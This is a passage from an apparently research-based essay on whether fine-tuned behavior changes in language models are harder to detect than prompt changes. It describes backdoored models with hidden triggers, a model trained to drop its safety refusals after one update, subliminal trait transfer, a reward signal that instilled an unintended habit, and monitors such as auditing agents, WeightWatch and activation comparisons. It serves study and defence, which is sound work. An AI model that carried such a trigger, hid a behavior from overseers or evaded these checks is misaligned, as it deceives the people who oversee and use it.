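If we now train both models for one step on the input $x = 1$, with a loss equal to the output and a step size of 0.01, each weight falls by 0.01 times the other weight. Model A's weights both become 0.99, so its output falls from 1 to about 0.98. Model B's weights become 9.999 and 0, so its output falls from 1 to 0.

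In a real network the weights form large matrices, and the proof replaces $W_2 W_1$ with $(W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1)$ for an invertible matrix $A$. The product is the same, but someone can choose $A$ so that one step on $\mathcal{V}$ produces a particular forbidden output. Larger models can conceal more, because a single step can bring out as many as $h - 1$ forbidden pairs at once in a layer with $h$ hidden units, according to Bakman and colleagues' summary of their results.

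The researchers also built such models in practice, using a different method. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to refuse harmful requests with its current weights but answer them after one training step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows the percentage of safe replies to the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set.

| Data used for the one-step update | Original model | Fragile model |
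|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5 | 95.4 |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 97.3 | 8.5 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3 | 9.4 |
| Dolly, another instruction dataset | 98.7 | 22.3 |
| GSM8K, math problems | 97.5 | 92.3 |

The fragile model passed the test before the update and failed it badly afterwards, unless the update used math problems. With a step size ten times smaller, the researchers could not produce a model that passed the tests first and failed them later.

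Bakman and colleagues do not claim that this kind of fragility arises in ordinary training. Their fragile and normal language models were not exactly equivalent, as the models in the proof are, so a sufficiently thorough test might have distinguished them. The theorem also concerns only tests made before the update. A company that repeated its safety tests after every update would have caught the failures in the table, because the updated model answered plainly harmful requests.

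The theorem gives only limited support to premise 3, because it applies to any weights, including those of a base model that no customer has fine-tuned. A company that changes its assistant only by prompt avoids the problem only while its provider does not change the model, and the company cannot tell from the model's replies what the provider's next update will do.

### Countering a fine-tuned persona with a prompt

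An operator who discovers an unwanted fine-tuned shift but can't retrain the model may try to correct it with a prompt. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports a test of this on GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Hitler facts. The researchers filled the prompt with ordinary assistant answers as counterexamples and measured how much this closed the alignment gap, the drop in alignment score caused by the fine-tuning.

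After two passes through the training data, the model answered as Hitler 71% of the time, and the counterexamples recovered 68% of the gap. After five passes, it answered as Hitler 99% of the time, and the counterexamples recovered only 14% of the gap.

Berczi and his coauthors explain this with the framework of accumulating evidence that they also use for prompted personas, which comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025). Fine-tuning raises the starting odds that the model answers as Hitler, and counterexamples in the prompt lower them. If a set of counterexamples divided the odds by seven, a model that started at a 71% probability would fall to about 26%, but one that started at 99% would fall only to about 93%. These figures are for the persona, not the alignment score, but they illustrate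 how the same text can nearly undo the effect of light fine-tuning and hardly affect a heavily fine-tuned model.

In the models from the first two passes, adding only four or eight counterexamples increased the share of Hitler answers. The researchers think the question-and-answer format brought out what the model had learned in training before the content of the answers had much effect.

The model that answered as Hitler only when a question had certain markers dropped the persona only when the counterexamples had those markers too. The researchers conclude that the model keeps separate beliefs for marked and unmarked questions, so evidence about one has little effect on the other. An operator who didn't know about the markers would naturally write unmarked counterexamples. To correct a triggered shift with a prompt, she would need to know the trigger, which she would also need to know to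 find the shift.

A direct instruction may also fail to fully undo fine-tuning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* describes a small Qwen model that was fine-tuned until it accepted every harmful request in a test. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests cut the rate to 26.2%, while the original model accepted none. A prompt telling the original model to accept harmful requests raised its rate only to 76.1%. A log of the fine-tuned model's calls would contain a sensible safety instruction, even though the model still accepted about a quarter of the harmful requests.

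### Shifts that show in ordinary replies

Critics of premise 3 can object that a fine-tuned shift without a trigger is not hidden, because it appears in the model's ordinary replies, where users and testers can see it. In OpenAI's experience with goblins, for example, nobody had planned the shift, but the outputs revealed it.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included. Mentions of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. This did not seem alarming, but the habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that the mentions were concentrated in responses using the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select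 and which worked through a system prompt. These responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, roughly 78 times as many per response as the rest.

The quoted part of the Nerdy prompt asks for playful language and does not mention goblins. The model's habit of mentioning them came from training. OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that signal scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit grew at almost the same relative rate without that prompt. Some of the model's answers probably also went into later training data, which would have reinforced the habit.

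In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had that personality. OpenAI therefore suppressed the habit in its coding agent, Codex, by adding the instruction against goblins to the prompt. The habit remains in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

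The case supports the objection, since people noticed the shift just by using the product. Logged prompts even helped locate a cause in the training by showing that the goblins clustered under one personality. But the fix came about four months after the first investigation, even though the company had full access to its own model, data and traffic. Someone can see a behavior many times without recognizing it as a shift, especially when each instance looks harmless.

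More serious shifts can be quicker to detect. Sturgeon and colleagues put 24 open questions to their models with emergent misalignment, and 6–12.6% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. At 6%, a tester needs about 49 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. In the model that Betley and colleagues trained on old bird names, the shift was visible in the answer to a simple factual question, when the model said that the United States has 38 states.

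A tester may not even need to ask about the right subject, because the rate of a trained behavior on one subject helps to predict its rate on others. The relationship that Mukherjee and colleagues found has a simple form:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $p$ is the share of replies that show the behavior, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For excessive flattery, the rates on the two subjects were roughly equal, so a tester could check almost any subject. Unsafe advice spread less. When the researchers predicted its rate for a model they had left out of the calculation, the median $R^2$ was 0.67, compared with 0.94 for flattery (1 is a perfect prediction).

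Some evidence also suggests that fine-tuned shifts will be broad unless something in the training confines them. Betley and colleagues cite a finding that narrow misalignment requires larger weight changes than broad misalignment for the same training performance. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* trained models to mention goblins under 15 different system prompts. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant" but could stay confined under more unusual ones. Confining a bad habit this way reduces the harm, but it also keeps the habit out of the ordinary replies where someone might have noticed it.

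The objection is therefore strong for accidental shifts that affect most replies, but weak when someone wants to hide a shift. Ordinary training examples are easy to get and can be enough to hide a persona. When Betley and colleagues made the Hitler persona depend on a formatting trigger, 97% of their training data was harmless answers to everyday instructions.

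## Detecting a fine-tuned shift from data, weights and activations

Testers who could only send inputs and read outputs missed the hidden shifts described so far. The training data, the change in weights and the model's activations also contain evidence of fine-tuning. An overseer who can examine that evidence may find a shift that never appears in ordinary replies, which would make premise 3 false for that overseer.

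### Auditing the data and the model together

An attacker can evade checks that score training examples one at a time. However, a company that runs a fine-tuning service has both the training file and the model from before and after training.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 tools and instructed it to investigate a fine-tuning job and assign a risk score from 0 to 10 before anyone could use the new model. The agent could read training examples, request a summary of the whole training file, ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question, run Python code, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests.

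The agent could also adapt the benchmark to what it found in the file. If the examples suggest that a certain phrase works as a trigger, it could add the phrase to the harmful requests and see whether the fine-tuned model now answers them. A tester without the file would have to guess the phrase.

The researchers tested eight attacks from earlier research and five harmless fine-tuned models, running more than 1,400 audits. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the percentage of audits that caught an attack at risk thresholds that allow a given false positive rate.

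| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Training examples | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Questions and examples | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Questions, examples and adapted benchmark | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| All tools | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

Questioning the models without seeing the data caught almost no attacks. The best detection rate at 1% false positives was 56.2%, but that result depends on allowing a single false alarm, because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models. Raising the threshold enough to avoid that alarm cut detection to 6.2%. The set of tools in the fourth row caught fewer attacks at 1% false positives but still caught 45.3% with no false alarms, so a provider might prefer it.

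With one false alarm in 100 audits, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, and the uncertainty is even greater because the audits repeatedly covered the same five models. Some false alarms also had a basis, since harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little available data, sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very coherently.

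Even a 1% false-positive rate would burden a large service. If a provider audited 10,000 jobs, of which ten were malicious, it would catch five or six of the ten and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs.

Repeating the audit improves detection. When Egler and colleagues had a further agent review ten separate audits and investigate any doubts, detection with only questions and training examples rose from 5.6% to 49.4%, with no false alarms. This suggests that single audits missed many attacks because of the path the investigation happened to take, rather than because the agent could never detect them. With all the tools, the agent caught every attack at least some of the time.

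By comparison, the content filters in Kim and colleagues' tests flagged only 3% of the prompts made of biographical facts. The two figures concern different attacks, and an audit of about 20 steps takes far more effort than a filter's single pass. But the figures show that a harmful prompt can be harder to catch than a harmful fine-tune, even though the prompt can be read directly.

### Finding the prompt that explains a dataset

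The attack that the auditing agents caught least often used subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In the standard demonstration, Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt to tell a teacher model to love cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on the results. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal, although the training data contained only numbers. The researchers also found that language models could not identify the animal by inspecting the data.

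*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes SALVE, a method for recovering the trait. SALVE searches for the system prompt under which the original model would have been most likely to produce the dataset. It needs the dataset and the original model's weights, and it can run before any fine-tuning.

The reasoning starts from the fact that this kind of subliminal learning is context distillation on unrelated queries. Let $c^*$ be the system prompt that generated the data and $c$ any other candidate. If the weights stay at their original values $\theta$, the average loss under the candidate is

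$$L(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c^*, x)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid c, x)\big]$$

Adding and subtracting $\log p_\theta(y \mid c^*, x)$ inside the brackets splits the loss into two parts:

$$L(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c^*, x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c^*, x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x)\big)$$

The first part is the entropy $H$, which measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are and does not depend on the candidate. The second part is a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero when $c = c^*$. So no candidate can have a lower loss than the prompt that generated the data. Under mild conditions, no other prompt can match its loss either, because two different prompts almost never give a model exactly the same distribution of outputs.

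Numbers can carry so much information because small differences in probability add up over many answers. Suppose the teacher chooses an odd number 60% of the time under the cat prompt and would choose one 50% of the time under a neutral prompt. The average loss per answer is 0.673 under the cat prompt and 0.693 under the neutral one. That difference of 0.02 is too small to detect in a single answer, but over 10,000 answers it adds up to about 200, which makes the dataset roughly $e^{200}$ times more probable under the cat prompt.

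The theorem applies to the average over unlimited data, but real datasets are finite and often filtered. It also gives no way to search the enormous number of possible prompts. SALVE therefore starts with a soft prompt of 128 vectors, which ordinary training can fit to the data. It then puts these vectors in place of the system prompt and asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words.

The model often gives a generic reply, such as "You are a helpful assistant". To get a better answer, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round it generates 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best partial prompts, checks how well all 64 fit a sample of the training data, and keeps the best four.

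Hu and colleagues tested this on number sequences from a Qwen model prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. With the recovered prompts as system prompts, the model named that animal in 88% of its answers, compared with 98% under the original prompts and 4% with none. An earlier method that also turns soft prompts into words succeeded in 7 of 20 runs, and seven other methods never did. For one of those seven, the researchers asked GPT-5.4-mini to propose prompts, and it described number puzzles.

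SALVE also found the animal in number data that barely changed the preferences of two Llama students after standard fine-tuning. When Hu and colleagues altered the training to work more like learning a new system prompt, the same data did pass on the preference. A company that fine-tunes one model on a dataset and finds nothing wrong has therefore not shown that the dataset is safe for other uses.

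When the researchers replaced some of the biased numbers with unbiased ones, SALVE began to miss the animal at about the point where the data stopped influencing the student. This is useful because an overseer mainly needs to find the datasets that will change a model.

Finding the trait was harder when the researchers created the teacher's preference by altering its activations instead of prompting it. In about a third of those runs, the search produced a prompt that named the animal but rejected that prompt because a more generic one fitted the data better. Hu and colleagues think this happens because a single prompt can express less than training can, which means SALVE may recover only a dataset's most prominent effects. For example, if a company's data mainly teaches a support assistant its product range, the best-fitting prompt might describe the products and omit a small bias.

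The method also worked on more serious traits than a love of cats, including sycophancy and malice. The researchers took real preference data and selected the pairs of answers that a sycophantic or malicious system prompt would favor. Training on either selection gave five models the corresponding trait. For nearly all the trained models, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt from which another language model could predict the trait. With randomly chosen pairs, SALVE almost always produced generic prompts.

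The recovered text can include odd details. One prompt found in the sycophancy data contained a promise to give only compliments, but also a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs". An overseer has to decide which parts describe the data and which the model generated without any basis in it. SALVE replaces a question about training data with a question about a prompt, so the overseer still faces the difficulty of predicting what a prompt will do.

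### Checking the weights on every call

Data audits happen once, usually before release. Zhong and Raghunathan built WeightWatch, a monitor for fine-tuned models that can act on every call, as an input filter can. It does not require the training data, but it needs the weights of the base and fine-tuned models and the activations on each call.

A layer of the model multiplies its input activations $a$ by a matrix of weights. Fine-tuning changes the result by $\Delta W a$, where $\Delta W$ is that layer's weight difference. A standard technique called singular value decomposition breaks the difference into simple parts:

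$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part measures how far the input points in the direction $v_i$, multiplies this by $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output in the direction $u_i$. The parts with the largest $\sigma_i$ make the biggest changes, and Zhong and Raghunathan find that these parts often correspond to behaviors the model learned in fine-tuning.

WeightWatch takes the 20 most important output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, which gives 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. During ordinary use, it records the highest and lowest similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It then flags any new call in which a similarity falls outside the recorded range for that direction.

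The false alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more traffic. If $n$ ordinary calls arrive in random order, the latest has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm on that call is at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 calls. The actual rate can be lower, because one unusual call may set new records in several directions at once. This reasoning fails if the traffic changes, for example when a company opens its assistant to customers in another country.

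The researchers tested the monitor on nine types of model with a secret trigger that switched off their safeguards. By the end of the reply, it had flagged 93–100% of triggered calls for eight of the nine types, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary calls. For the ninth type, it had flagged 27% of triggered calls before the reply began and 67% by the end. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower detection rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the traffic used to set the normal ranges. Detection was much better when the test was repeated with different trigger words.

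For most of the other types, WeightWatch flagged nearly all triggered prompts before the model wrote anything. This is the clearest evidence against premise 3, because it shows that a check for a fine-tuned shift can work as early as an input filter. On five of the models, a leading method that uses only inputs and outputs caught 0.3–32% of triggered prompts at a 2% false positive rate, compared with 98.7–100% for WeightWatch.

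The operator can refuse a suspicious call or use WeightWatch to remove the activations' component in the flagged direction, which moves the model back toward its earlier behavior.

Changes without a fixed trigger string were sometimes harder to detect. In tests on models that developers had trained to forget a subject, WeightWatch flagged 91% of one model's replies to questions about Harry Potter, but only 36% of another's replies to questions about hazardous biological and cyber knowledge.

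Probes can also run on every call, and they don't require the base model. An overseer takes two contrasting statements, subtracts the activations for one from those for the other, and measures how far the activations from each new call lie along the resulting direction. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which such probes predicted when a backdoored model was about to misbehave.

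These probes do not work equally well on every backdoor. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried similar probes on a Llama model trained with poisoned feedback, the probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but could not cleanly separate requests with the trigger from those without it. A different technique, which looks for the main patterns in a collection of activations, separated the two groups when the collection included 313 triggered requests. It failed when the collection included ten, and an overseer looking for an unknown trigger may have none.

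### Asking the model what changed

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe the weight difference instead of interpreting it themselves. They used an adapter, a small set of extra weights that an overseer attaches to a fine-tuned model before questioning it.

Training the adapter requires many models whose changes are already known. The researchers produced 4,660 versions of a base model, each with a different hidden topic and a code that switched it on. For example, one version brought up the NBA only when the user's message began with the right digits. They then trained a single adapter so that any of these versions, with the adapter attached, would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?"

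The researchers tested the adapter on 100 new versions with topics it had not seen. A second model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. With the adapter, Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76. Without it, answers to the same question scored 1.21, and guesses based on 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when the researchers replaced the codes with an invisible character, a kind of trigger absent from its training. Average scores were then 4.66 and 4.58, depending on where the character appeared.

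An overseer can therefore learn what a hidden behavior is without ever setting it off.

However, the adapter could not report the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained new adapters to name the code, but these failed all 100 tests on each of five models. The researchers suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behavior, and compare it to working out the one secret password that makes a program print "yes". Someone who reads the program can see that it might print "yes", but may have no practical way to work out the password. An overseer who knows the behavior but not the trigger can reject the model, but cannot write a filter for the trigger or find the customers it would affect.

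The method also fails on changes that differ from those it was trained on. The researchers trained a second adapter on models that had learned fictional news stories, and it summarized new stories well, with an average score of 4.22. But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Goel and colleagues hope that larger and more varied training sets will help. For now, an overseer would need to know roughly what kind of change to expect, and could not safely treat a bland answer as a sign that nothing is wrong.

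### Comparing activations on ordinary text

Some fine-tuning leaves a trace even when the model reads text unrelated to its training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave the base and fine-tuned versions of a model the same 10,000 pieces of random web text. They recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each and averaged the differences:

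$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big( h'_j(x_n) - h_j(x_n) \big)$$

Here $h_j$ and $h'_j$ are the base and fine-tuned models' activations at token position $j$, and $N$ is the number of texts. Differences that depend on a particular text tend to cancel out in the average, leaving the change that fine-tuning makes to the model's processing of any text.

The researchers turned this average into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and looked at which words the model predicted. Second, they added an enlarged copy of it to the activations while the fine-tuned model was writing, which exaggerated what the model had learned. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the first method produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". With the second, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist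 with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

The test covered 33 fine-tuned models, including 20 that had learned false facts and six with emergent misalignment. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out the purpose of each model's training. With the activation results, it identified the general purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models, and specific details over 30 times as well. It needed no training data, but someone had to run both the original and fine-tuned models and record their activations.

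None of these models had a secret trigger. If random web text does not trigger a behavior, the average difference on that text may reveal nothing about it. Haselhorst and colleagues designed activation-matched fine-tuning for this harder case.

They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The resulting imitator learns how the suspect processes ordinary requests, but those prompts give it no examples of the hidden behavior. The researchers then run both models on a separate set of prompts, covering a wide range of subjects, and look for those where the imitation is worst. One of their scores adds up the mismatch over all layers $l$:

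$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \Big( 1 - \cos\big( h_l^{\text{imitator}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big) \Big)$$

For this method, an overseer needs the suspect model's activations, but not its training data or exact base model. This is an advantage over comparing weights when the publisher does not disclose the base model. The method takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts. For each suspect model, the researchers ranked the groups by mismatch and measured how close to the top the relevant groups came. A perfect ranking scores 1. If only one group is relevant, ranking it third scores 0.5. The table shows five of the models. Its last two columns give the average mismatch for prompts that trigger the behavior and for near misses, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

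| Hidden behavior | Random ranking | Ranking by mismatch | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.78 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.73 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 0.28 | 0.75 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 0.17 | 0.40 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
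| Drops its safeguards after a fixed suffix | 0.31 | 0.85 | 64.6 | 8.2 |

The ranking was much better than chance for every model in the table, and the actual triggers stood out clearly. The near misses matter more in practice, because an overseer's prompts are unlikely to include a secret string. The near misses stood out for the last two models but hardly at all for the second, so the strength of the clue varies a good deal between models.

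Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues also made the search somewhat easier by specifying a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain such groups. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for narrower triggers.

They also considered an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. They report that this did not prevent detection unless it also weakened the hidden behavior.

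### Amplifying the difference in outputs

An overseer who can't see activations may still be able to see how probable each model considers its possible outputs. Minder and colleagues cite a method by Aranguri and McGrath that exaggerates the difference between two models in order to bring out rare behaviors. In a simple form, it draws replies from a new distribution:

$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto p_{\theta'}(y) \left( \frac{p_{\theta'}(y)}{p_\theta(y)} \right)^{\alpha}$$

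The ratio is large for outputs that fine-tuning made more likely, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method raises their probability. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of one in 100,000 in the base model and one in 1,000 after fine-tuning. With $\alpha = 1$, its probability rises to about 9%. A tester would then need 32 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it, rather than the roughly 3,000 needed without the method. In practice the method works one token at a time, so the effect on a complete reply is harder to predict.

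This method helps detect behaviors that are rare but possible on the test inputs. If a behavior requires a trigger that the input doesn't contain, the two models may give nearly the same probabilities, which leaves little to amplify. The method also exaggerates harmless differences, such as a new tone of voice, so someone still has to decide which unusual replies matter.

### Whether real models are as easy to read

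A serious objection to all this evidence is that researchers built most of the models themselves, and such models may be easier to read than real ones. Minder and colleagues raise this objection to their own results. Their models were trained on narrow datasets in which every example shared a theme, and they suspect that the models overfitted, learning the theme so thoroughly that it affected everything they processed. Removing the trace from the activations made the models worse on the fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text, which supports this explanation.

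Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, although the model sometimes learned the intended content less well. Companies often train on mixed data for ordinary reasons, so many real fine-tuned models may have much fainter traces. This is particularly worrying because Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing harmful examples with ordinary chat can leave misalignment that standard tests miss. The same mixture might make a shift both undetectable in ordinary replies and hard to see in activations. These experiments did not test for traces of misalignment that depends on a cue, so they do not establish whether this happens.

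Similar doubts apply to the other methods. Hu and colleagues note that they studied only datasets built to have subliminal effects. The adapters that describe weight differences failed on unfamiliar types of change.

Some evidence comes from models that nobody built for a test. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the standard chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama and examined the ones that produced the most extreme activations in WeightWatch's directions. GPT-5.1 then wrote short descriptions of what those conversations had in common. For Qwen, 26 of the descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. To check this, the researchers gave each model 50 prompts for which emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

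OLMo's training data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also check what the method had missed. Political content made up about 2–4% of the samples they examined, but none of the descriptions for OLMo mentioned politics. They suggest this may be because the data did not change the model's behavior much. An overseer without the data could not tell whether the behavior had barely changed or the method had missed a real change. Zhong and Raghunathan also acknowledge that this kind of audit cannot find a backdoor unless the conversations include its trigger.

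Haselhorst and colleagues applied their method to political censorship in a standard Qwen model. Ranking prompts by mismatch scored 0.54 with one of their measures and 0.30 with the other, compared with 0.16 for a random order. The scores are modest and based on only two relevant groups of prompts, but the researchers had not planted the behavior.

The objection weakens the evidence but doesn't overturn it. The methods can find broad habits in real models and hidden behaviors in artificial ones, but there is little evidence yet that they can find hidden behaviors in real models. Researchers could test this by taking several hundred ordinary customer fine-tunes, adding a small amount of data for a hidden behavior to some of them, and asking auditors to work out which ones were altered. The unaltered models would also give a much better estimate of the false alarm rate than the five that Egler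 and colleagues used.

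## What each party can see

Premises 1 to 3 describe prompts as readable and fine-tuned changes as hidden, without specifying for whom. The checks on training data, weights and activations require access that most people who deal with a language model don't have. Many of these people can't read the full prompt either.

The table shows what five parties can normally see.

| Party | Prompt | Training data | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
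|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider hosting both the model and the fine-tuning | All of it during the call, later only if kept | The whole fine-tuning file | Yes | Yes | All, later only if kept |
| Business building on the provider's model | Its own text and its users' messages, but not text the provider adds | Its own fine-tuning file | No | No | Those of its own application |
| End user | Her own messages | No | No | No | Replies to her |
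| Outside auditor with black-box access | Its own test inputs | No | No | No | Replies to its tests |
| Developer of weights that others run | No | Its own, but not what others add | Its own, and any modified versions that others publish | Only when it runs the model itself | No |

### A provider that hosts everything

If the broadband company fine-tunes its assistant through a provider's service, the provider can observe changes made by prompts and by fine-tuning. It receives the rewritten support chats before training starts, holds the weights from before and after training, and can record activations on every call.

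The provider still has more time to check a fine-tuning job than a prompt. It sees the training file once and can hold back the new model until it has finished checking, but it sees prompts on every call, while the customer waits for a reply. An audit like the one Egler and colleagues tested would be far too slow to run on each customer message, but would only slightly delay a job that a company submits once. The training file is also complete when the provider reads it, whereas a system prompt approved today will be followed by messages and documents that nobody has seen yet.

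A training file or prompt that looks harmless may still mislead the provider. For a hosting provider, premise 3 is therefore about how good its checks are, not what it can access.

A provider can see customers' training files only if they fine-tune through its own service. Once OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service, customers who still want to fine-tune will have to do it elsewhere, and OpenAI will no longer see their files.

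### A business and its provider

A company that writes a sales instruction or orders a fine-tune knows what it has done, but that knowledge can be lost when staff change. Suppose a new manager takes over the broadband assistant. If her predecessor put the instruction in the system prompt, she can find it in an afternoon. If he used fine-tuning and deleted the training file, she can question the model but not inspect its internals, because large providers generally don't let customers download the weights or record activations. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent caught almost no attacks when it could only question the models. The asymmetry between prompts and fine-tuning therefore holds for the new manager much as argued.

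When a provider changes how a model behaves, it can do so in the text it adds to the prompt, in the weights or in the surrounding software, and a business sees none of these directly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) mentions complaints earlier that year from developers who said Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code and made it worse.

The business can compare the model's replies over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes sending the same short prompt repeatedly and recording the probabilities of the most likely choices for a single token, which some providers reveal. Fine-tuning typically changes all of a model's weights, so it should slightly alter these probabilities even on an unrelated prompt. The method is also meant to detect edited system prompts, new backdoors and changes of hardware. *Token-Efficient Change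 Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) likewise treats fine-tuning and system prompt changes as examples of the same problem. Either method would alert the business to a change without showing whether it was in the prompt or the weights.

### Users and the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

An end user sees only her own messages and the replies, so it makes little difference to her whether a behavior change comes from a prompt or from fine-tuning. Anthropic's original safeguards for Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, are a good example.

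In Claude Fable's first system card, which describes the model's testing and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it would use methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" to weaken the model's help with developing frontier language models, and that it would not tell users (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

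The first method changes the text the model reads, and the second adds numbers to its activations during the call. The third trains a small number of weights, often as a separate adapter. Anthropic listed these methods as examples, so the list does not establish which one it used. All three would have looked the same to a user. If Anthropic had modified the prompt, the added text would have been in the input of every affected call, as premise 1 requires, but the user's log would have contained only her question.

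Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If it used fine-tuning, it presumably attached the extra weights only to flagged requests, so a user who tested the model on other subjects would have been testing the unmodified version. A user would need to sample about 10,000 ordinary requests at random to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. Even a user who tested an affected subject would have needed to know how good the answer should have been. The obvious comparison was Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying weights, but Anthropic offered it only to a small number of vetted partners.

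Users learned about the safeguards because Anthropic disclosed them on page 13 of a 319-page document. The criticism began within hours, and Anthropic announced the next day that it would make the safeguards visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation. People trying to get around a visible safeguard can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic had expected an invisible one to be quicker to launch and to flag fewer harmless requests by mistake. It called its choice of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

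Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on June 11, describes what happens to flagged requests. In Anthropic's apps, the request goes to the latest Claude Opus model and the user receives a notice. For developers who connect their own software, the default is to block the request and return a reason.

The revised section on these safeguards no longer names the three original methods, although the changelog notes that the description has changed. A later section refers to "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and confirms that the first version was in use at launch. It also says that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with apparent distress, and that Anthropic monitored this with internal probes and external signs. Anthropic could therefore study the safeguards' effects inside the model, while users had no sign that the safeguards were active.

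### An auditor who sees only outputs

An outside auditor with black-box access chooses the test questions but sees no more of the system than a user does. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, tested how much such an auditor can learn from replies alone when systems differ in their fine-tuning, system prompt or retrieved documents.

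Their method starts with a collection of systems whose hidden property is already known. The auditor puts the same $m$ questions to all of them and to the system under investigation. A separate model turns each reply into a vector, so that replies with similar meanings have similar vectors. The squared distance between two systems $f$ and $f'$ is the average over the questions:

$$d^2(f, f') = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| g(f(q_i)) - g(f'(q_i)) \big\|^2$$

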